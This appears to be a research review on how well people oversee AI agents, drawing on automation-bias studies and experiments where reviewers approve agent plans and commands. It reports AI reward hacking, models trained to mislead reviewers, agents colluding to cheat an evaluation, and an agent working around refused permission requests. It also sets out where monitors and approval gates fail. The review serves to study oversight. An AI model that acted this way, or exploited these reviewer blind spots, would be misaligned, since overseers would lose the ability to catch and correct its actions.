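A MONA agent plans ahead only as well as its overseer can. In theory, it would do as well as an ordinary agent if the overseer's approval reflected perfect foresight and the training were perfect. If the approval reflects how an expert would finish the task, the agent should earn at least as much reward as the expert.

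To test the effect of poorer foresight, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox. The fully short-sighted agent then failed the task more often. Letting it learn from rewards a few steps ahead restored much of its performance, and even with a lot of noise, some horizon worked well without hacking. But looking further ahead also made hacking more likely. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, although it avoided hacking better than with very noisy approval.

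MONA also has a larger drawback that is harder to measure in a toy environment. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would rarely, if ever, learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. For this reason they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could usually notice and fix. That advice seems weaker now that OpenAI's agents have worked together to cheat on an evaluation.

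### Approval that depends on results

It is tempting to improve an overseer's foresight by showing them what actually happened. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used its score as the approval. Multi-step hacking came back. They rank ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis for the approval | Consequence |
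|---|---|
| How the overseer would finish the task themselves | Very safe, but excludes plans the overseer couldn't complete |
| The overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be | Often the best choice, and the kind used in the main tests |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
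| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulation | Close to ordinary training, apart from hacks the simulation can't represent |
| The actual result | Identical to ordinary training |

Other work still trains agents on results. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) concentrates training on the steps where a different action would have turned failure into success, and checks this against the outcome. That is sensible when the outcome is easy to verify. In the storage job, freed space is easy to verify, but the loss of an irreplaceable file may go unnoticed for months, so results would be a poor training signal.

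The most direct follow-up to MONA is *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by an independent researcher (Heath, 2026). Heath confirmed the original contrast from the released data, then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. Two small classifiers estimated how likely each step was to belong to intended behaviour or to hacking, and the difference between their estimates served as the approval. The best version never hacked, but showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of games.

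This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Longer training could bring back the agent's competence, the hacking, or both.

### Learning what gets approved

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits inside a single step. If a planner writes a whole plan at once and the overseer rates it once, the whole plan is a single step, and training can reward the planner for making a bad plan look good. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. The overseer might therefore rate the inventory, the choice of files and the method of deletion separately.

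Companies already have a lot of experience rewarding single outputs for looking good, because they train chatbots this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second model predicts people will rate highly.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes answers better or only more convincing. They gave 35 paid reviewers three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story, and 10 paid programming students ten minutes to judge each piece of code. Both groups saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

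| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Code, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The reviewers were still making an effort, since those judging code spent slightly longer on the later programs. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

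For a while this was the standard demonstration that approval training undermines reviewers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then examined the code and found serious flaws. The stories were cut so short in training that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model never saw the stories. Since the model usually had no way to find the correct answer, it could increase its reward only by sounding correct.

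Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with a newer model, full stories and a reward model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49%, about what guessing would give, to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two set-ups. They accept the general claim that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead.

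The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary approval training weakens reviewers. But the flawed set-up closely resembles an approval gate where the reviewer has only the planner's account to judge by.

The ratings are also less reliable than they look. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared pieces of text, and the researcher secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many of their first choices were not firmly held, though it doesn't show that those choices were wrong. Wu also found that between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupted before the reward signal halved, so occasional careless ratings shouldn't ruin it. Even then, the standard accuracy measure hardly changed, so developers might not notice that their overseers' judgements had become unreliable.

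### When approval training helps the next reviewer

Training on results alone can also make a model's work harder to review. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check.

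Kirchner and colleagues then added a smaller model as a verifier, trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded the larger model for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. During training, people got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The helpful solutions were correct less often than those of the model trained on correctness alone, a loss of accuracy that the researchers call a legibility tax.

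The same pressure to convince reviewers thus helped them in one role and hurt them in the other. In the helpful role, any correct solution received a higher reward than any incorrect one, and persuasiveness affected only the ranking among correct ones. Setting rewards this way requires knowing the right answers during training, which is easy in school mathematics but harder for plans. A developer could, however, build practice storage accounts in which the irreplaceable files are known.

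Approval training should therefore make a reviewer's job easier when the overseer in training can check more than the reviewer can. An overseer with an afternoon and the company's list of required records can teach a planner to flag irreplaceable files, which helps an employee who has five minutes and an incomplete listing. If the overseer has only the same five minutes and the same listing, training favours any plan that people in that position would approve, and the planner's remaining mistakes will tend to be ones the reviewer misses.

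Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer rates it can make single-step hacking more likely. Overseers could reduce this risk by scoring proposed actions without reading the planner's explanations.

It also helps if people can read what training has taught a model. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and had a second model repeatedly rewrite its instructions to earn more reward. When this produced frequent hacking in their three test settings, the instructions usually described the hack in plain language. An automated monitor caught hacks more reliably by reading those instructions than by reading the written reasoning of models that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. Deleting the offending passages reduced the hacking and improved performance on the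 intended task. However, Biddulph and Carroll chose simple hacks that need no written reasoning, and they told the program that deleted the passages which hack to remove.

A company that runs an approval gate will collect thousands of decisions that look like ideal data for training its planner. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics, and the comparison applies to a gate's reviewers too. A company that trains on their decisions can test the effect by giving reviewers plans with known mistakes, some written by the planner before the training and some after. If reviewers approve more of the later plans and catch fewer of the mistakes, the planner has become more persuasive without becoming safer.

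## What earlier research found about people checking machines

If a company plants mistakes in its agent's plans, reviewers will probably miss some of them, even before anyone trains the planner on the reviewers' decisions. Psychologists have run similar tests for decades, first with students and airline pilots and more recently with doctors. Most of the machines in those tests were much simpler than an AI agent, and nobody had trained them to be persuasive.

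*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can, often because they consider the human operator unreliable, and then rely on the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people who no longer do a job gradually lose the skill. If the computer considers more factors than a person can, or decides faster, the operator can't check a decision by working it out again and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Similarly, an employee whose agent has always sorted the backups may not know what is in them.

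### Omission and commission errors

Researchers distinguish two ways of relying too much on a machine. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In the storage job, an employee makes an omission error if they never ask about the encryption key because the plan doesn't mention it. They make a commission error if they approve deleting the customer database because the agent called it redundant, even though it is on the list of records to keep.

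Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both. They had 80 students perform a simulated flight task that included watching gauges and responding to events. Half had only the gauges, which were always right. The other half also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the gauges and recommended responses.

When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended the wrong response, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though it contradicted their training and the gauges. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design.

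Carelessness alone can't explain the omission errors, because students without the computer aid caught nearly all the same events. According to *Automation*, a report on this line of research, people with the aid did modestly better on the events it handled correctly. If that advantage were 5 percentage points, the aid would improve overall accuracy as long as it failed to announce fewer than about one event in nine. That calculation counts every event equally, though, and deleting the only copy of a database does far more harm than keeping a redundant file.

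### What pilots missed when a machine asked for consent

Olson and Sarter's 2001 experiment is closer to an approval gate, because the automation needed the pilot's agreement before it acted, whereas the students only monitored a system. Olson and Sarter asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions on matters such as altitude and route. Each descent contained a different conflict, and a pilot who noticed it could refuse the proposed action or intervene.

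Some of the conflicts were in the clearance itself, and others were in how the automation would carry it out. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines several types of conflict, each with a rough equivalent in the storage job.

| Type of conflict | In the cockpit | In the storage job |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance breaks another flight constraint or regulation | The request covers records the company must keep |
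| Impossible goal | The clearance is to descend to an altitude above the aircraft | The request is to free more space than the files take up |
| Machine does less than expected | It carries out only part of the clearance | It skips a locked folder |
| Machine does more than expected | It also changes settings the pilot wanted to keep | It deletes log files as well as backups |
| Machine uses an unexpected method | It follows the clearance in a way the pilot doesn't want | It erases files instead of moving them to the trash |

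Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly when the clearance was acceptable and the problem was in how the automation carried it out. They were most likely to miss these problems when the automation did more than they expected.

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) gives an example of such an extra action. When a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions already stored for the approach, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. But if the pilot has only switched to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to respect those restrictions.

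Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots finding it hard to predict what the automation would do. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the particular readings that should confirm what they expect, rather than scan all their instruments. This works when the machine leaves something out, because the expected reading doesn't appear, but it works badly when the machine does something extra, because the change may show up on a display that the pilot has no reason to check. In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

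Reviewers of AI agents' plans could easily make the same mistake. A reviewer who asks "Does this plan do what I asked?" is more likely to notice missing steps than extra ones. The reviewer also needs to know everything else the plan would change, and ordinary software could list those changes without relying on the agent's description.

It is less clear whether people check better when they do more of the work themselves. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, pilots whose clearances were loaded into the flight computer automatically knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, they responded slowly or looked for the problem in the wrong place, and could end up troubleshooting an autopilot that was working properly. An earlier experiment with aircrews suggested instead that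 automatic loading might help crews detect errors, perhaps because it left them free to think about what the clearance meant. Typing in the details may therefore help a reviewer who would otherwise pay no attention, but distract one who would have used the time to think.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control contributed to poor detection, as one would expect, but so did low trust in the automation. The second result is hard to explain, but it is a reason to doubt that making reviewers more suspicious of a machine is enough to make them check it better.

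### Why people stop checking

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed automation bias and complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a machine, largely to divided attention. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't remove it. An employee who reviews the storage plan between two meetings is in the situation where these errors are most likely.

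People also **learn to trust a reliable machine**. Someone who has approved 200 sound plans has real evidence that the next one will be sound, and may reasonably spend the time on something else. But the agent's record is little help in telling whether a particular plan is the exception. When a reviewer skips a check, usually nothing goes wrong, which makes the next check easier to skip.

Rare faults make this worse. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful and a proper check takes five minutes, even a perfect reviewer spends about 83 hours for each harmful plan they find. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Reviewing separate plans is more varied than watching a display, so the half-hour limit may not apply directly, but long runs of acceptable plans still give reviewers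 poor practice at spotting a bad one.

Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers miss different things. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation didn't flag and to follow its wrong instructions. Crew members may have relied on each other, but they were also using the same automation. A second reviewer who reads the same summary of the storage plan could miss a problem for either reason.

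In that study, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because a trained person can question a recommendation on the screen but still won't know where to look for a problem the system hasn't flagged.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights and found that telling them they would be accountable for their decisions made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

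Pilots in the same study also tended to "remember" seeing expected evidence that wasn't there. A reviewer can therefore sincerely report checking something they never saw. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers check the backups needs a record of which files they opened.

### When the machine chooses the action

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared more and less automated versions of the same task. It ranked the versions in each experiment by how automated they were and correlated the rankings with how well people performed. More automation went with better performance when everything worked (a correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1), and with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34).

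The harm was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Among experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. One plausible explanation is that people who receive a recommendation don't have to keep track of the situation as they would if they chose the action themselves.

An agent that proposes plans has already crossed this line, even if it has no execution authority. To avoid crossing it, an agent in the storage job would report each file's age, when someone last opened it and whether another copy exists, and let the employee choose what to delete. That would take longer, but the employee would have a reason to look at the files.

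The −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it appears. Only two of the six experiments that crossed the line from informing to recommending measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis's team ran both. Jamieson and Skraaning, who examined the meta-analysis's results from complex work environments, have "lingering questions" about whether its ranking method can support such conclusions. Taking over from a broken machine is also different from noticing that a working machine has proposed something harmful. The meta-analysis is a reason to test agents that inform without recommending, but it can't show how many more bad plans their users would catch.

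### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments are closer to the reviewer's job because the doctor sees a recommendation, can examine the evidence, and makes the final decision. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard breast-imaging scale. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

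| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so the drop includes both the loss of useful help and the harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports a study of 223 health professionals that compared AI advice with no advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice made people significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

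Language models have the same effect on at least some doctors who know how to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. According to FindATrial's copy of the trial's registration, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, doctors needed at least ten hours of training in using language models to take part. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases.

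Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy. Those given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment, and their accuracy in choosing the most likely diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the doctors' accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures how much errors in the advice reduced accuracy and can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it. The newsletter AI-Rx described the 14 points as a reduction from exposure to AI, which the trial didn't test.

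It isn't yet clear what would reduce automation bias. In January 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a study from Lahore University of Management Sciences, began testing whether doctors follow bad advice less often if they know the model's usual accuracy and see a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The colours will help only if they tend to show low confidence when the model is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, so reviewers of complicated plans may be especially likely to defer.

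Doctors don't always copy what a machine gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. This is good evidence that doctors in that setting didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale. However, the trial didn't deliberately give doctors wrong advice, and the notes may also have been similar because the doctors made little use of the chatbot.

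### When people reject good advice

People can also fail to benefit from a machine that is usually better than they are. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 doctors on written cases. All had their usual resources, and some could also use GPT-4, now a very old model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

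The doctors who could use the model therefore gained little from it. Some may have rejected correct answers, but others may have asked poor questions or hardly used it, so the 16 points don't measure rejection alone. The problem may be fixable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or use it more collaboratively.

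A general warning to trust AI less would reduce some of these errors and increase others. A reviewer who refuses half of all plans at random stops half of the harmful ones, but also half of the useful ones. This reviewer catches more harmful plans than someone who approves everything, but is no better at telling harmful plans from useful ones. To do that, a reviewer needs evidence about the particular plan, such as whether another readable copy of a file exists.

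### What may be different for AI agents

The participants in these experiments usually had something reliable to check the machine against. The students in Skitka and colleagues' study had accurate gauges, and the radiologists had the mammograms. A reviewer who has only the agent's summary could do worse than these participants while trying just as hard. Direct access to the files would help, though the students' results show that people don't always use good evidence when they have it.

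Someone reviewing a plan is often likely to have more time than a pilot in a descent, who has to decide quickly. A request to delete old backups, for example, can usually wait until tomorrow. The reviewer loses this advantage if the account is about to run out of space or if 50 other requests are waiting.

Agents are also less predictable than a flight computer. Pilots can learn that changing the runway deletes the altitude restrictions, because the software does this every time. An agent may free storage space differently each week, and its behaviour may change when the company switches models. The pilots mainly struggled to predict a fairly consistent machine, so this part of the research probably understates the problem for people checking agents.

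Olson complained that automated systems show pilots what they are doing but rarely why. When asked, an agent can explain why it wants to delete a file, which would help a reviewer if the explanation were accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that a language model's fluent, assured writing could make people too confident in its advice, but notes that the studies it covers didn't test this directly.

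Wrong advice was also unusually common in the medical experiments. It appeared in three of six cases in the trial in Pakistan and in 12 of 40 later mammograms in the radiology experiment, so participants had repeated chances to notice that the machine was unreliable. A good agent would make far fewer mistakes and do less harm overall, but its reviewer would have less reason to watch for them.

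## Whether people scrutinise agents' plans and requests

Since 2025, researchers have directly tested how well people oversee AI agents by giving them flawed plans to approve, dangerous commands mixed in with routine ones, and finished work with hidden defects. Several of these experiments make it possible to distinguish how much effort reviewers make from whether they catch the problem. A reviewer can read a plan closely, edit it and run extra checks, and still approve the harmful step.

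### Approving and editing whole plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the closest test of whole-plan approval. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday jobs in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model. It wrote a numbered plan for each job and then turned each main step into a single action.

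About half of the participants could edit the agent's plan, and the rest had to accept it as written. Within each half, about half could also approve or correct every action as the agent worked, while the others only received the result. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

Three of the plans were sound. The other three had flaws, none of them dangerous:

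- The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent would carry out only one of them.
- The credit card plan left out the step of looking up the full card number.
- The repair plan ended with a notification that the agent had no tool to send. In the run that He and colleagues published, the agent requested the repair twice.

Only 3% to 27% of participants, depending on the plan and the group, correctly distrusted the flawed plans. Between 75% and 97% correctly trusted the sound plans, but mostly because they trusted nearly every plan. Among the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, an average of about 13% distrusted a plan, whether it was flawed or sound. Across the whole study, trust in a plan barely correlated with its quality (0.06). Trust was more clearly related to perceived risk, and was lower when the job felt riskier (−0.29), so people seem to have reacted more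 to the job than to the plan.

The 3% to 27% range is a somewhat harsh measure. The agent got the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs despite the missing step in the credit card plan, so people who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome. The currency plan is a fairer test because it never worked without edits. Of the people who couldn't edit it, 80% to 89% trusted it.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. But editing raised quality on only one job, the currency exchange, and lowered it on four, including all three that had started with a sound plan. Even on the currency job, where the plan needed one step split in two, only 10% to 13% of editors got the right result. On the alarm job, the agent got the right result in 89% to 95% of cases when people left the plan alone and in 75% to 82% when they could edit it.

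Editors deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them (394 times versus 183). In the storage job, a reviewer who wants a shorter plan might remove the step that looks for a second copy of each file. If reviewers can edit plans, any automatic checks should therefore run on the edited plan as well as the original.

Approving each action helped on one task, booking a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The share of participants who got the right bookings rose from 3% to 6% when nobody could intervene to 22% to 23% when they could correct each action. More than three-quarters of those who could correct actions still got the wrong bookings, although they had the request to compare with the itinerary.

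Involvement also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence, but it did not make their trust more accurate. One participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

A current agent would rarely write plans with these flaws, so the study can't show how often plans are bad today. People also had to remember a rule from the tutorial to spot the flaw in the currency plan, whereas anyone who knows the company can see why its customer database shouldn't be deleted. But newer models write more convincing plans, which may make their remaining mistakes harder to notice.

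### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of per-action prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

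Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, and the other 910 approved it. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other requests.

Approval fatigue would produce that decline, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who clicks through requests quickly is more likely to reach the fiftieth, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was random.

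It also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests. This matters because someone who refused one request in seven at random would catch about 14% of dangerous commands without reading any of them. People refuse far less often than that in ordinary use, which suggests that some testers did recognize the danger. The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command, but people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder.

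Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. It published the figures when announcing that an automated reviewer would replace most permission requests by default, which lets its agent work for longer without interruption. That interest is more likely to have influenced the design of the test than the count of refusals. The announcement gives no examples of the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Even so, the catch rate would have to be several times higher for the human reviewers to be considered reliable.

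### Why people refuse more plans than commands

Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, its customers refuse 3% of requests to approve a single action and 39% of the plans that Claude presents. This difference does not necessarily mean that people review plans about 13 times as carefully.

People do seem to engage more with plans, but they can object to a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger. It may be based on a misunderstanding of the request, use the wrong software library, or involve far more work than anyone wanted. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful. People who refuse 39% of plans would turn down 390 of those 1,000, and at least 389 of the 390 would be harmless. The harmful plan could easily be among the 610 they approve.

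Interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents support this reading (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*). The developers put a lot of work into drafting plans with the agent, partly to avoid having to repair the code later. Rejecting drafts was a normal part of this work. They asked why the agent had proposed two classes instead of one, added details, sent the plan back, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show what they meant.

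In the storage job, the employee might refuse the first plan because it leaves old video files alone, then approve a second version that deletes the videos too. Both versions delete the customer database. This counts as a refusal in the statistics, and the employee did read the plan, but to look for files it had missed rather than files it should keep.

The 3% figure is also ambiguous, because most requests to run a command are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Reviewers' responses to the planted command are much better evidence of inattention than the high approval rate.

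People can also turn the requests off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Nearly half have written rules that let such commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. The 97% approval rate covers only the requests people still receive, so an administrator who looks at approval rates alone would miss the people who have switched them off.

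### Checking the work and missing the defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined the steps between effort and detection in more detail. They asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained why. In the other two it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

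In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the mistake. A participant had to think of testing refunds with a case such as a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 silent defects and recorded how far each participant got.

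| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked a risk that the requirements raised | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39%. Almost everyone made some effort, so laziness explains few of the failures. The most common failure was checking the wrong thing. In 23 cases people only reran an existing example, asked the agent in general terms to check its work, or did something similar. In five cases they had the evidence on the screen and misread it.

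A reviewer in the storage job could fail in the same way. They might open four of the old backups, see that each contains what the agent said, and approve the plan. But opening the backups can't reveal that one of them is the only copy. To find that out, the reviewer would have to look for a second copy elsewhere.

Participants usually didn't realise when they had missed a defect. Of the 43 defects that remained, 34 came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones. Asking reviewers at a gate how sure they are would therefore reveal little. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Participants who said they had been more thorough than usual were more likely to have found the defect.

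The researchers also looked for outward signs of good review. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart rate and breathing, but neither gave a reliable signal. People moved their eyes less in tasks where they fixed the defect, but when the researchers compared each person with themselves, part of this pattern disappeared and part reversed. The amount of typing and cursor movement wasn't a reliable sign either.

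The share of time participants spent without typing was more telling. It was 62% when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses. They also spent longer on the task when they fixed the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so making reviewers wait another five minutes wouldn't necessarily make them find more defects.

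Between the two rounds, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects that people fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but their checks were more often relevant and they understood the results better. The study had no comparison group, so the effect of the feedback can't be separated from that of practice.

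An obvious failure also seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 defects came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

These participants had finished code that they could run, which makes their job easier than approving a plan to delete live files.

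### What developers say they do

People's survey answers about their own reviewing are more reassuring. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

| Statement about permission requests | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
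| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |

Three-quarters of reviewers said they slow down for destructive commands. If that were accurate, 86% of testers would be unlikely to approve one. The two groups were different people in different settings, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. But people who skim requests may not slow down for dangerous ones because they don't notice the danger. People may also remember only the requests that made them stop, and so overestimate how careful they are.

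Interview participants described why careful people stop reading agents' requests. One reads and approves each request and finds it exhausting. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to go faster. A third worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and stopped caring. A fourth reads nothing when a deadline is three hours away, and ships the code if it works when tested.

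Much of this is reasonable. Some participants paid less attention to requests when the agent worked in a restricted environment, and some were more careful at work than on personal projects. It makes sense to skim a request to read a file in a test folder. Skimming becomes a problem when a consequential request looks like the harmless ones around it. In the storage job, the request to delete the customer database would appear in the same box, with the same button, as 38 requests to delete files that nobody needs.

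Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent either. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study used shortcuts to review work after the agent had finished. Many treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, so if the plan looked good, they assumed the work was good. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct and skimmed summaries for anything odd. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it was working.

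These shortcuts save a great deal of time, and the researchers present them as sensible ways to handle more output than anyone can read. Relying on the plan is the riskiest, because agents often depart from their plans. A developer who spends an hour on a plan and then doesn't compare the result with it has checked what the agent planned to do, but knows much less about what it did. The study covered only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers, and the participants mostly gave agents short tasks. People who leave agents running for hours may supervise them differently.

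### Whether experience helps

Experience with the work itself seems to help people catch an agent's mistakes more than experience with agents does. In the Python study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often handed multi-step tasks to an agent were not detectably better at catching its mistakes than people who rarely did. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are rough, but their order is what one would expect if finding a defect depends mainly on knowing what could go wrong.

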